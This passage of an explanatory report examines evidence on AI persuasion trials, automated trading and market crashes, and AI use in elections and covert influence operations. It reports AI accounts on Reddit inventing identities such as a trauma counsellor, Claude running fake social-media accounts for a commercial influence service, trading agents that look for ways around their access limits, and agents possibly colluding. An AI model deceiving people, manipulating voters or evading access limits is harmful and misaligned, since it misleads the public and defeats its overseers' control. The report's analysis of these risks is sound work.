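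More worryingly, listeners in the 2026 experiments could not tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. The number of accurate claims predicted the persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims did (75% compared with 89%).

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. The freedom to reject reasons offers less protection if people receive 37 claims in 15 minutes and can't inspect most of them. In a commentary on Lin and colleagues' trials, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models told to be truthful can still spread "uneven inaccuracies" because their knowledge is better on some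 subjects than others.

### What remains after some months

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months after the conversations. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the persuadees from the first three experiments to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero and left AI 1.5 points ahead.

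About four and a half months after the charity experiment, its participants received another £1 and again chose how much to donate. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The team had not preregistered either follow-up.

Earlier trials suggest that much of the loss comes early. After one month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 experiments, and about a third of the effect remained in Lin and colleagues' election trials. At ten months, about a seventh of AI's effect remained. If it had faded to that level at a steady rate, more than 80% would have been left after one month. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and topics.

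Some beliefs may change for longer. Linch describes a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The study did not compare GPT-4 with human persuaders.

A single conversation of about 14 minutes produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points, which is small but not trivial. Its persistence makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. No trial has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. An effect also does not have to last to influence some decisions, such as a vote the next day.

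### Does a label weaken the message?

One proposed defence is to tell people when an AI wrote a message. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect.

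Other studies have found that people respond differently when they know a text came from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which.

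The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues measured how far people moved towards an AI's conclusion, which people can do even while saying they find its argument unconvincing. Acting on legal advice also requires more trust in the adviser than agreeing with a policy does. The wording of the label could matter too, since "expert AI" is more flattering than what most laws would require. Participants in Lin and colleagues' trials knew an AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their preferences.

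A warning about the persuader's motives may work better than a label that only names AI as the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people thought it had a political bias. The model was arguing for the consensus among economists, so distrust also made good arguments less persuasive.

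### Paid volunteers and everyone else

The people in the main trials had signed up for online surveys, and the researchers paid them to take part. They discussed a subject chosen for them, and did so for longer than most people would spend on a political message from a stranger. Someone who closed the window after ten seconds would not read the 37 claims. AI's lead held in nearly all of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but none of those subgroups included people who would never join such a study.

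The conversations also took place entirely in writing, where a model's speed matters most. In speech, an AI would have to slow down to a pace people can follow, so it could not deliver 294 words at once. A canvasser on a doorstep can use her voice and face, and the person at the door may find it harder to walk away. It is less clear how much a human persuader would gain from being there in person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

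All the persuaders were strangers, so the trials did not compare AI with a friend, doctor or colleague whom the person already trusts. They also did not test chatbots that people were already familiar with, such as one they had used every day for a year.

Linch guesses that AI's ability to persuade, broadly defined to include skills such as building relationships and getting attention, is somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. He gives the laboratory results less weight than his impression that AI has so far persuaded few people in real life. The direct comparison, in which AI did better than professionals, seems better evidence than an impression about written conversations with a willing listener. But the trials provide little evidence about persuasion in his broader sense, since they supplied the listener and the attention in advance.

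The nearest thing to a trial on people who had not signed up for one was a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich. They had AI accounts argue with users of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts were more successful than about 98% of the forum's human users. In an OpenAI test that asked contractors to rate arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. The forum's users want to hear opposing arguments, which makes them unusually easy to persuade. The accounts also made up identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so it is impossible to tell how much of their success came from these lies rather than from the arguments.

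## What is observed in markets where programs already trade

Programs have competed with people in real markets for decades, leaving a long record to compare with the experiments. In 2001, Das and colleagues at IBM had software and people trade with each other on equal terms in a laboratory auction, and the software earned about 20% more. It had no information about companies or the economy, and based its offers on recent bids and prices.

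### Races for old prices

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs place and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second. They make money partly by buying from a dealer whose offer has become too cheap, as in the earlier example of the shares at $50.00. The dealer's program races to cancel the offer before other firms' programs can buy, because the exchange handles messages in the order they arrive.

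Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race between trading programs. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used the London Stock Exchange's record of all messages, including those that arrived too late, for nine weeks in 2015. It found about one race a minute for each of the largest British shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

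The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount a price can move). Altogether, the races cost investors around 0.5 basis points of what they traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and his co-authors estimated that such races are worth about $5bn a year across the world's stock markets. That figure assumes other exchanges resemble London, so it is much less certain than the London results.

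Machines win trading races that last 10 microseconds because no person can react that fast. As machines have become faster, the faster ones have mostly taken money from slower ones, without increasing the total profit available. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied price gaps between two investments that both track the S&P 500, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

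Programs have also taken over much of the dealers' own work. Virtu Financial, a firm whose computers quote prices in thousands of securities, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. It did this by making a very large number of trades with a tiny average profit on each, and it did not need to predict next month's prices.

### The Medallion fund

The best evidence that machines can also out-predict a market comes from Medallion, a fund run by mathematician Jim Simons's company, Renaissance Technologies. The fund's programs look for weak statistical patterns in prices and trade on them automatically. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018.

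Cornell (2020), in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, points out that the fund never had a losing year in that period and had negative exposure to the market, so its returns were not simply a reward for holding shares. Luck is not a plausible explanation either, because a fund with an even chance of losing money each year would get through 31 years without a loss about once in two billion attempts. Medallion borrowed heavily, which made its returns larger than skill alone would have, but borrowing cannot turn a strategy with no edge into one that makes money every year.

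Its individual predictions were apparently only slightly better than chance. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, later the firm's co-chief executive, as putting its success rate at 50.75%. If each bet wins or loses $1, the average gain at that rate is 1.5 cents per bet. After 100 independent bets, the expected gain is $1.50, but the result typically varies by $10 through luck. After a million, the expected gain is $15,000 and the typical variation is only $1,000, so a loss is practically impossible.

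The fund is limited in size, as the theory of price impact predicts. Renaissance stopped taking outsiders' money, eventually bought out the remaining outsiders, and has kept the fund at roughly $10bn by paying out profits. If it had reinvested $10bn at 39% a year, it would have had about $270bn after ten years. Its owners are unlikely to have given that up if the strategy worked on such sums. Renaissance's larger funds for outside investors have done much worse. In 2020 the main one lost about a fifth of its value, while Medallion reportedly gained 76%.

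Medallion comes closer than any other known case to outsmarting a financial market over the long run. It is less clear whether this counts as AI outsmarting the market, because Renaissance employs a large staff of scientists who find the patterns, write the code and decide when to change it. Renaissance is the kind of competitor Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, an institution whose people use very good software, and it shows how hard it would be for an AI acting alone to beat such an institution.

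### Crashes caused by simple programs

Programs can also do a lot of damage without any special intelligence. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which the two main US market regulators reconstructed in a joint report that September:

1. Prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1bn. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price.
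2. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then tried to get rid of them. For a while they mostly traded with one another, which raised the volume without bringing in new buyers.
3. Because volume had gone up, the program sold faster.
4. The futures fell 3% in about four minutes, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in them for five seconds, and the price began to recover.
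5. Many dealers in individual shares had meanwhile stopped quoting serious prices. Some shares changed hands at one cent and others at $100,000, because the only orders left were ones that nobody had expected to be used.

At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points. Most prices were close to normal again by 3 pm, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

This is simpler than Barrat's story of funds copying each other's sales. The selling program was designed to react only to volume, not to price or other sellers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) later found that the high-frequency traders had behaved much as they did on other days, so the crash did not require any of them to malfunction either. People still disagree about how much the big sale mattered. US prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel,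 to give a false impression of selling.

The Knight Capital loss of 1 August 2012 had a more ordinary cause, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the company (2013). Knight, one of the largest dealers in American shares, was preparing for a new type of order:

1. A technician installed new software on seven of the eight computers that sent out Knight's orders, and missed the eighth.
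2. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched this function on.
3. When the market opened, customers' orders with that signal reached the eighth computer and started the old function. It kept sending orders to the market, because Knight had earlier moved the part of the code that counted how many shares it had already traded.
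4. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven computers where it worked. These then started to do the same thing.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460m and needed a rescue from other investors within days. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A limit on the total size of the program's orders would have helped, but making the program more intelligent might not have.

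Unlike those two events, the one in August 2007 probably involved herding of the type Hall described, in which many firms settle on similar strategies. Over three days, several funds that used computers to rank shares lost heavily, although the market as a whole moved little. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argue that one or more large funds sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash, which hurt every fund with similar holdings and forced some of them to sell too. Khandani and Lo inferred this from simulated strategies because they could not see the funds' actual trades. Still, it is a reason to think that programs can herd without being language models or copies of each other.

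### Funds that say AI runs them

Funds that advertise their use of AI have a much weaker record than Medallion. The first such exchange-traded fund (ticker AIEQ) started in 2017, used IBM's Watson system, and trailed the S&P 500 over the next seven years. *Do AI-Powered Mutual Funds Perform Better?* (Chen and Ren, 2022) found that a small group of American AI funds did better than similar funds with human managers, partly because they traded less, but no better than the market.

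*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey and colleagues, 2017) made a much larger comparison, covering hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. After adjusting for risk and exposure, funds that followed computerized rules performed about as well as funds where people chose the investments. Most of the team worked for or advised Man Group, which sells computerized funds.

We can learn little about language models from this evidence. Models able to work as trading agents are so new that no fund run by one can have even five years of results, and a fund with ordinary luck would need far longer to demonstrate alpha.

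Fund records also leave out many failures. Suppose 100 AI funds earn 5% on average in a year, and the 30 worst, which lost 10% on average, then close. A database that drops closed funds will show investors only the 70 survivors, which earned 11.4% on average. Luck can also look like skill. Among 1,000 funds with no skill and an even chance of beating the market each year, about 31 will beat it five years in a row, and those are the funds that advertise.

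Secrecy distorts the evidence in the opposite direction, because anyone with a model that reliably beats the market has good reason to hide it from rivals, who could copy it and remove the profit. Researchers are free to publish tests of trading agents partly because the agents don't make money. The lack of a public success is therefore weak evidence that none exists, but stronger evidence against a very large one. Big investors in American shares must report many of their holdings every quarter, and banks, tax authorities and losing rivals would probably notice someone making tens of billions a year. Medallion kept its methods secret for decades, but people still knew it was beating the market.

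### Bots on prediction markets

Prediction markets such as Polymarket record their trades on a public blockchain, where failed accounts stay visible, so good figures on how programs perform there should be possible. The most quoted figures come from CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a commentary by a Canadian river researcher. He writes that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are reportedly bots, and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets.

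He gives no source for the first figure beyond "reportedly". He credits the second to an analytics company, LayerHub, and to data from the news site CoinDesk, but doesn't explain how anyone identified the AI agents. The blockchain records a wallet's transactions but not who or what controlled it. An account that trades all night and reacts within a second could be run by a language model or by a 50-line script that doesn't process news at all. One person can also open many wallets, so 30% of wallets may represent a much smaller share of traders.

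If both figures are right, bots are overrepresented among the winners, since 30% of 20 accounts would be six. But a list of the biggest winners leaves out the losing bots, of which there may be thousands. Some winners need no forecasting skill. If a contract that pays $1 for "yes" costs 48 cents and the matching "no" contract costs 49, buying both costs 97 cents and always pays $1. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo et al., 2025) estimated that traders made about $40m on Polymarket in a year from this and similar mismatches. Such profits go to whoever is fastest, as in the London races. That might explain how bots can top the rankings on a site where 17 of the 21 language models in Yu and colleagues' trial lost money.

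The commentary is better evidence of how easy it has become to build a trading agent. Its author had never traded before, but in six days he used an AI coding tool to build a system that reads news, estimates probabilities, sizes each bet and trades on its own around the clock. He doesn't expect his edge to last, but he reports no profits, so it is unclear whether he had one.

### What financial firms let agents do

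Surveys show that many financial firms use AI agents but few let them trade. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of respondents in the financial sector used agents in some form. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* cites this figure in a discussion of trading bots, but it counts respondents who use agents for any task, including summarizing research or sorting customer complaints.

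The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, asked more specific questions in a survey published on 26 October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the percentage of firms that use agents at each level of independence. The last column assumes that all 105 firms that completed the full survey answered the question.

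| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

A firm can have agents at several levels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Even agents with broad autonomy may not trade. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), firms were willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and messages to customers. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting future plans.

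These are the firms' own answers, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that they describe only the firms that took part. An average over firms can also mislead when a few of them are very large. Lewis Silkin reports that the ten biggest users had 62% of the AI systems that respondents considered highly important. If one of those ten gave its agents control of a large portfolio, the risk to the market might increase even though the 2% would hardly change.

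JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater say they do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November that 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) summarizes in Chinese. A Vietnamese account, Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, says more precisely that the ban applies to AI agents. This narrower description is more plausible, because large trading firms have used automatic programs for years and Bridgewater launched a fund in 2024 that relies mainly on machine learning. The firms presumably distinguish between a program whose rules or statistical model they have tested at length and an agent that can work out a new course of action by itself.

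The firms have practical reasons for caution. Báo Mới also reports that Ron Minsky, who helps run technology at the trading firm Jane Street, described a serious security problem with agents that look for ways around their access limits. A trading agent that did this would be dangerous even if its forecasts were excellent.

### What the Bank of England and traders expect

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, reached a similar view of advanced AI across finance in April 2026. But Breeden wrote in her letter that month that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more advanced AI. The Financial Policy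 Committee asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

By June she was more concerned about the speed of change. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that she told a central bankers' conference in Portugal that trading firms still used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to check everything an agent does. The summary of the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) focuses instead on the danger of AI finding and exploiting flaws in financial firms' software.

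In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten *liquidity*, the willingness of dealers and others to trade at any moment (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 12 November). Two and a half years earlier, Hall had called his own account of AI herding a thought experiment. His warning is still about what agents could do, and the evidence for collusion comes mainly from simulations.

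Two weeks later the committee published the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which says that AI agents have become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents show how hard they are to control, both individually and in groups. The committee's view of how much agents are actually used had barely changed since April. It still considered their use in functions that matter to the whole system to be limited, according to Business Quarter. The committee also pointed out that agents could speed up withdrawals and sales in a crisis even if each did what its owner wanted.

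Traders are more relaxed. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in believing this, though the survey and the bans at large firms suggest that they are right about current practice. It is harder to judge how long this will last. If one firm made a lot of money by letting agents trade, its competitors would have a strong reason to drop their bans, and practice could change faster than a survey every two years would detect.

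The traders' reasons also apply mainly to people who work for large institutions. Someone trading from home has no clients to reassure and no risk department to overrule the agent. The CNA commentary argues that the Bank is looking in the wrong place, because it counts agents at regulated firms and not the ones that thousands of individuals may have built. Most of those individuals' accounts are probably far too small to move a major market on their own. The commentary's concern is that many of their agents rely on the same few language models and would sell at the same moment. It gives no data on how similarly they trade, and neither the Bank's survey nor the public record of Polymarket wallets identifies which model, if any, is behind each order.

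## What is observed in elections and influence campaigns

American political campaigns have been quicker to use AI than large financial firms, which mostly keep AI agents away from their trades. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that 83% of campaign strategists and consultants surveyed by their trade body said they used AI regularly. Much of this use is office work, such as sorting data on voters. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns also spent heavily on AI-made advertisements and let models hold text conversations with voters.

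Most of the available figures measure output, such as the number of advertisements, messages or articles. A few measure reach, or how many people saw or replied to them. Almost none measure whether anybody changed their mind or their vote.

### Fears and findings in 2024

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts warned before the 2024 presidential election of a "first AI election" in which voters could be flooded with *deepfakes*, realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. In *Promise and Peril*, Jackson and Harper (2025) also mention Russian attempts to interfere in the election with generative AI.

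AI-generated misinformation did not flood the major elections of 2024. Meta reported that December that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation on politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated during those elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They thought that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Both counts leave out fakes that nobody recognized, and neither measures persuasion in conversation, which hardly any campaign had tried with AI at the time.

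The technology has since become cheaper and better. A scene that once cost about $2m to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to an ad maker quoted in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Most of the models that beat champion debaters in 2026 came out after the 2024 election.

### AI advertising in the midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 cycle. It found at least $187m for the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The project looks for AI disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, so it misses advertisements that hide their origin well, and it says its count is too low (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are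 Pro-Republican*, 2026). Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search, but surely not most of it.

Some of these advertisements were obvious fantasies. In one, the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians plot inside a Trojan horse. Others were more deceptive. In a video from a Republican committee, the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico appears to make comments he never made. Only 27% of the advertisements found by mid-October carried an AI disclaimer.

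KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that strategists from both parties doubt the ads mattered much. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One Democratic strategist thinks the ads were often too absurd to win anyone over.

These are impressions, and election results can't confirm them. A candidate who lost by five points might have lost by six without the advertisements, or by four if the campaign had spent the money on something else. In the Texas primary, an advertisement supporting Ken Paxton depicted his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. Paxton's side then ran several deepfakes of Talarico, and Paxton lost. Someone who attributes the win to AI should probably attribute the loss to it too.

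### Campaigns that text back

Text conversations are much closer to the persuasion trials. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns giving their speeches, press releases and policies to an AI agent, which texts voters and answers their questions from that material. One company's system then scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to volunteer), and the campaign uses the scores to decide whom to contact again.

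Most people don't reply to the texts. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a House candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. Vector says that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, compared with a typical 14 minutes in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials. If so, a few thousand people talked about politics with its agents for an hour or more. But Vector sells this service, and people who chat with a campaign for an hour may be unusually lonely, curious or already sympathetic.

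Wisconsin Public Radio reported that, in the state's 2026 Supreme Court race, an AI assistant texted voters whom a campaign group had identified as undecided and offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but that is weak evidence that the assistant had an effect, just as Paxton's loss is weak evidence of no effect.

Even in the laboratory, models change people's views of candidates less than their views on most policies. In Lin and colleagues' 2024 trial, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him. Hackenburg and colleagues' models moved people by about 13 points on British policy questions.

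A texting firm could test its agents fairly easily by not texting a random half of its list and later checking who voted, since turnout is a public record in most states. No such result from the midterms seems to have appeared by the end of November.

### Voters who ask a chatbot themselves

Voters also consult chatbots that no campaign sent them. Estimates of how many do so vary widely:

- 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election, according to Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*.
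- About 25% of eligible voters have asked one about a candidate while deciding how to vote, according to a civic group's chief executive in Reuters' *Exclusive-US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*.
- At least 38% have received election information from an AI summary in a search engine, according to the consultants' survey.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because people may read an AI summary above their search results without counting it as using a chatbot. The 25% figure may also include questions about earlier elections.

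Most people do not ask chatbots whom to vote for. Bode and Groome describe work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that between 5% and 18% of queries in his collections of chatbot conversations were political, and that far more of these asked for facts than for judgements.

Wrong information could affect turnout even if nobody intends to persuade anyone. Kevin Greene, a Princeton researcher, found that answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly about 92% to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If 8% of adults each asked one such question, between 0.4% and 0.6% of all adults would get a wrong answer. Probably few of them would miss the election as a result, but nobody has counted. A study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found problems in more than a quarter of answers to basic election questions, but it counted incomplete and outdated answers as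 well as wrong ones.

Campaigns are trying to influence what chatbots say about candidates. Reuters saw a proposal for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, to publish hundreds of pages written for chatbots to find. The consultants would then check what the chatbots said about him and change the pages until the answers matched his platform. Somebody also built dozens of apparently AI-generated websites that posed as local newspapers to trick chatbots into favourable coverage of certain candidates. Neither the proposal nor the websites are evidence that any voter saw a changed answer. But if the method works, one page could affect thousands of conversations, including those with people who delete every campaign text they receive.

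### Covert influence operations

AI companies can see what covert operators type into their models, so their threat reports are often the best evidence of what those operators produce. The companies usually know much less about who read it.

In August 2024, OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation called Storm-2035 had used to write articles and social media comments, some of them about the presidential election. Most of the posts OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments.

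Anthropic described a more sophisticated operation in April 2025. A commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for political clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. The operators seem to have wanted a steady presence in conversations more than viral posts, so this doesn't prove that the operation failed.

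In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 invented news stories, by seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill as saying the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. The operation therefore deceived some editors, unlike Storm-2035's posts, which were ignored. Readers may also trust a local paper more than an unknown account. It is unknown how many people read the stories or whether they believed them.

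In an earlier paper, published in 2025, Linvill and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a Russian propaganda site disguised as an American newspaper. After the site began using an OpenAI model, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The extra output from AI adds to the site's influence only if more people read the articles.

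Companies report only the operations they detect, and an operator who runs an openly available model on private computers leaves no trace with them. So careless operations are probably overrepresented in the reports.

### From one conversation to an electorate

A simple formula connects the trials to an election:

average shift = share of people reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect retained

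In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points, or about 15%, remained after five to ten months. If 10% of voters had one such conversation that long before an election, the average shift across all voters would be 0.10 × 1.9, or about 0.19 points.

This shift is on an opinion scale, not in votes, although some people do change sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that among people who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it right after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. Most of those people probably cared less about the policy than voters care about their party.

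| Scenario | Voters reached | Points left per person reached | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, months before | 10% | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| The same by text, at Parsi's reply rate | 1.7% | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| One conversation, the day before | 10% | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| One a month, the last the day before | 10% | 21.5 | 2.2 |
| An everyday chatbot with a slight slant, once a month | 25% | 2.15 | 0.5 |

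The fourth row shows the effect if every conversation adds 12.9 points and 40% of the total remains after each month, roughly what the 2025 experiments found for a single conversation. The total grows from 12.9 to 18.1 and then 20.1 points, and levels off at 21.5. The last row shows the effect if a chatbot with a slight slant is a tenth as persuasive. It still shifts average opinion more than the first scenario does, because people use the chatbot on their own initiative and keep coming back.

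Repeated contact may work less well than this. Vote Forward, which sends letters encouraging people to vote, found in its *2025 Results* that letters had no effect on people who had already received one in 2024, although they worked well on similar people who had not. Popular chatbots might also lean in different directions, in which case their effects would partly cancel out, as would the effects of two campaigns with equally good agents.

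A conversation may also have less effect on voters than on paid volunteers, because voters can delete a text at once. Public suspicion of AI could reduce the effect further. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warning people beforehand cut a model's persuasive effect by about 46% in two studies with 3,208 people.

Research on human campaigning also gives reason to expect only modest effects from AI. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on how people vote in general elections was zero. AI would have to be a good deal more persuasive than canvassers, letters and advertisements to have a visible effect in those elections.

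### Why an effect would be hard to detect

Measuring an effect in the field requires a control group, which must be very large if the effect is small. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a trial with about 148,000 voters around Houston. The researchers randomly chose half of them to receive videos, texts, postcards and advertisements about election safeguards. They could look up turnout for everyone, but they had to measure trust with a survey, which only about 6,400 people answered.

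With groups of that size, chance alone can easily produce a difference of half a percentage point in turnout, or 2.5 points on a yes-or-no survey question. To detect a change of 0.2 points in a candidate's share of the vote, researchers would need about a million people, half of them in the control group. Because ballots are secret, they would also have to rely on people's own reports of how they voted. But a change of that size can decide a close election. In 2000, a margin of 537 votes out of nearly 6 million determined who won Florida, and therefore the presidency.

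Researchers can't keep voters from using ChatGPT for a year, so the control group in any such trial would also include people who discuss politics with a chatbot. Researchers also often don't know where campaigns used AI. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* notes that it is hard to find out how many campaigns use AI to text voters, and covert operators deliberately hide their work.

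The lack of a measured effect in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that AI had none. It is stronger evidence against a large effect favoring one party. If AI had shifted the vote by five points in the states where one party used it most, analysts comparing those states with similar ones would have had a good chance of noticing. They would almost certainly have missed a shift of a tenth of a point.

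## What is known about AI's influence on political leaders

The 2014 warning was about leaders, but the trials in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters tested members of the public, and the evidence from elections is about voters. A prime minister usually knows more about a policy than a paid survey participant does. She also has advisers, hears from professional persuaders every week and has to answer for the result. These differences probably make her harder to persuade, but trials on the public can't show by how much.

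AI could affect a leader's decisions in at least five ways:

- advice, when the leader asks a model what to do
- briefings that staff draft with a model, so that its choices reach a leader who never used it
- false public opinion, such as thousands of letters from invented voters
- impersonation of a colleague or a foreign minister
- flattery from an assistant that agrees with whatever the leader already thinks

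There is more public evidence about invented voters and impersonation than about the rest, partly because leaders' chats and draft briefings are usually private.

### Letters from invented voters

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would answer letters written by a machine. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, on these letters and had it write new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between human and machine letters.

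Legislators replied to 17.3% of human-written emails and 15.4% of AI-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The headline slightly overstates the result, because the 1.9-point gap is probably real. If the emails were split evenly between the two kinds, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.4 points. Some offices must have noticed a difference or found the AI-written emails less worth answering. Reply rates were practically the same on gun control and health, but up to 4 points lower for AI-written emails on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

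Some of GPT-3's mistakes were easy to spot. One letter began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Models in 2026 rarely make such mistakes, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller gap.

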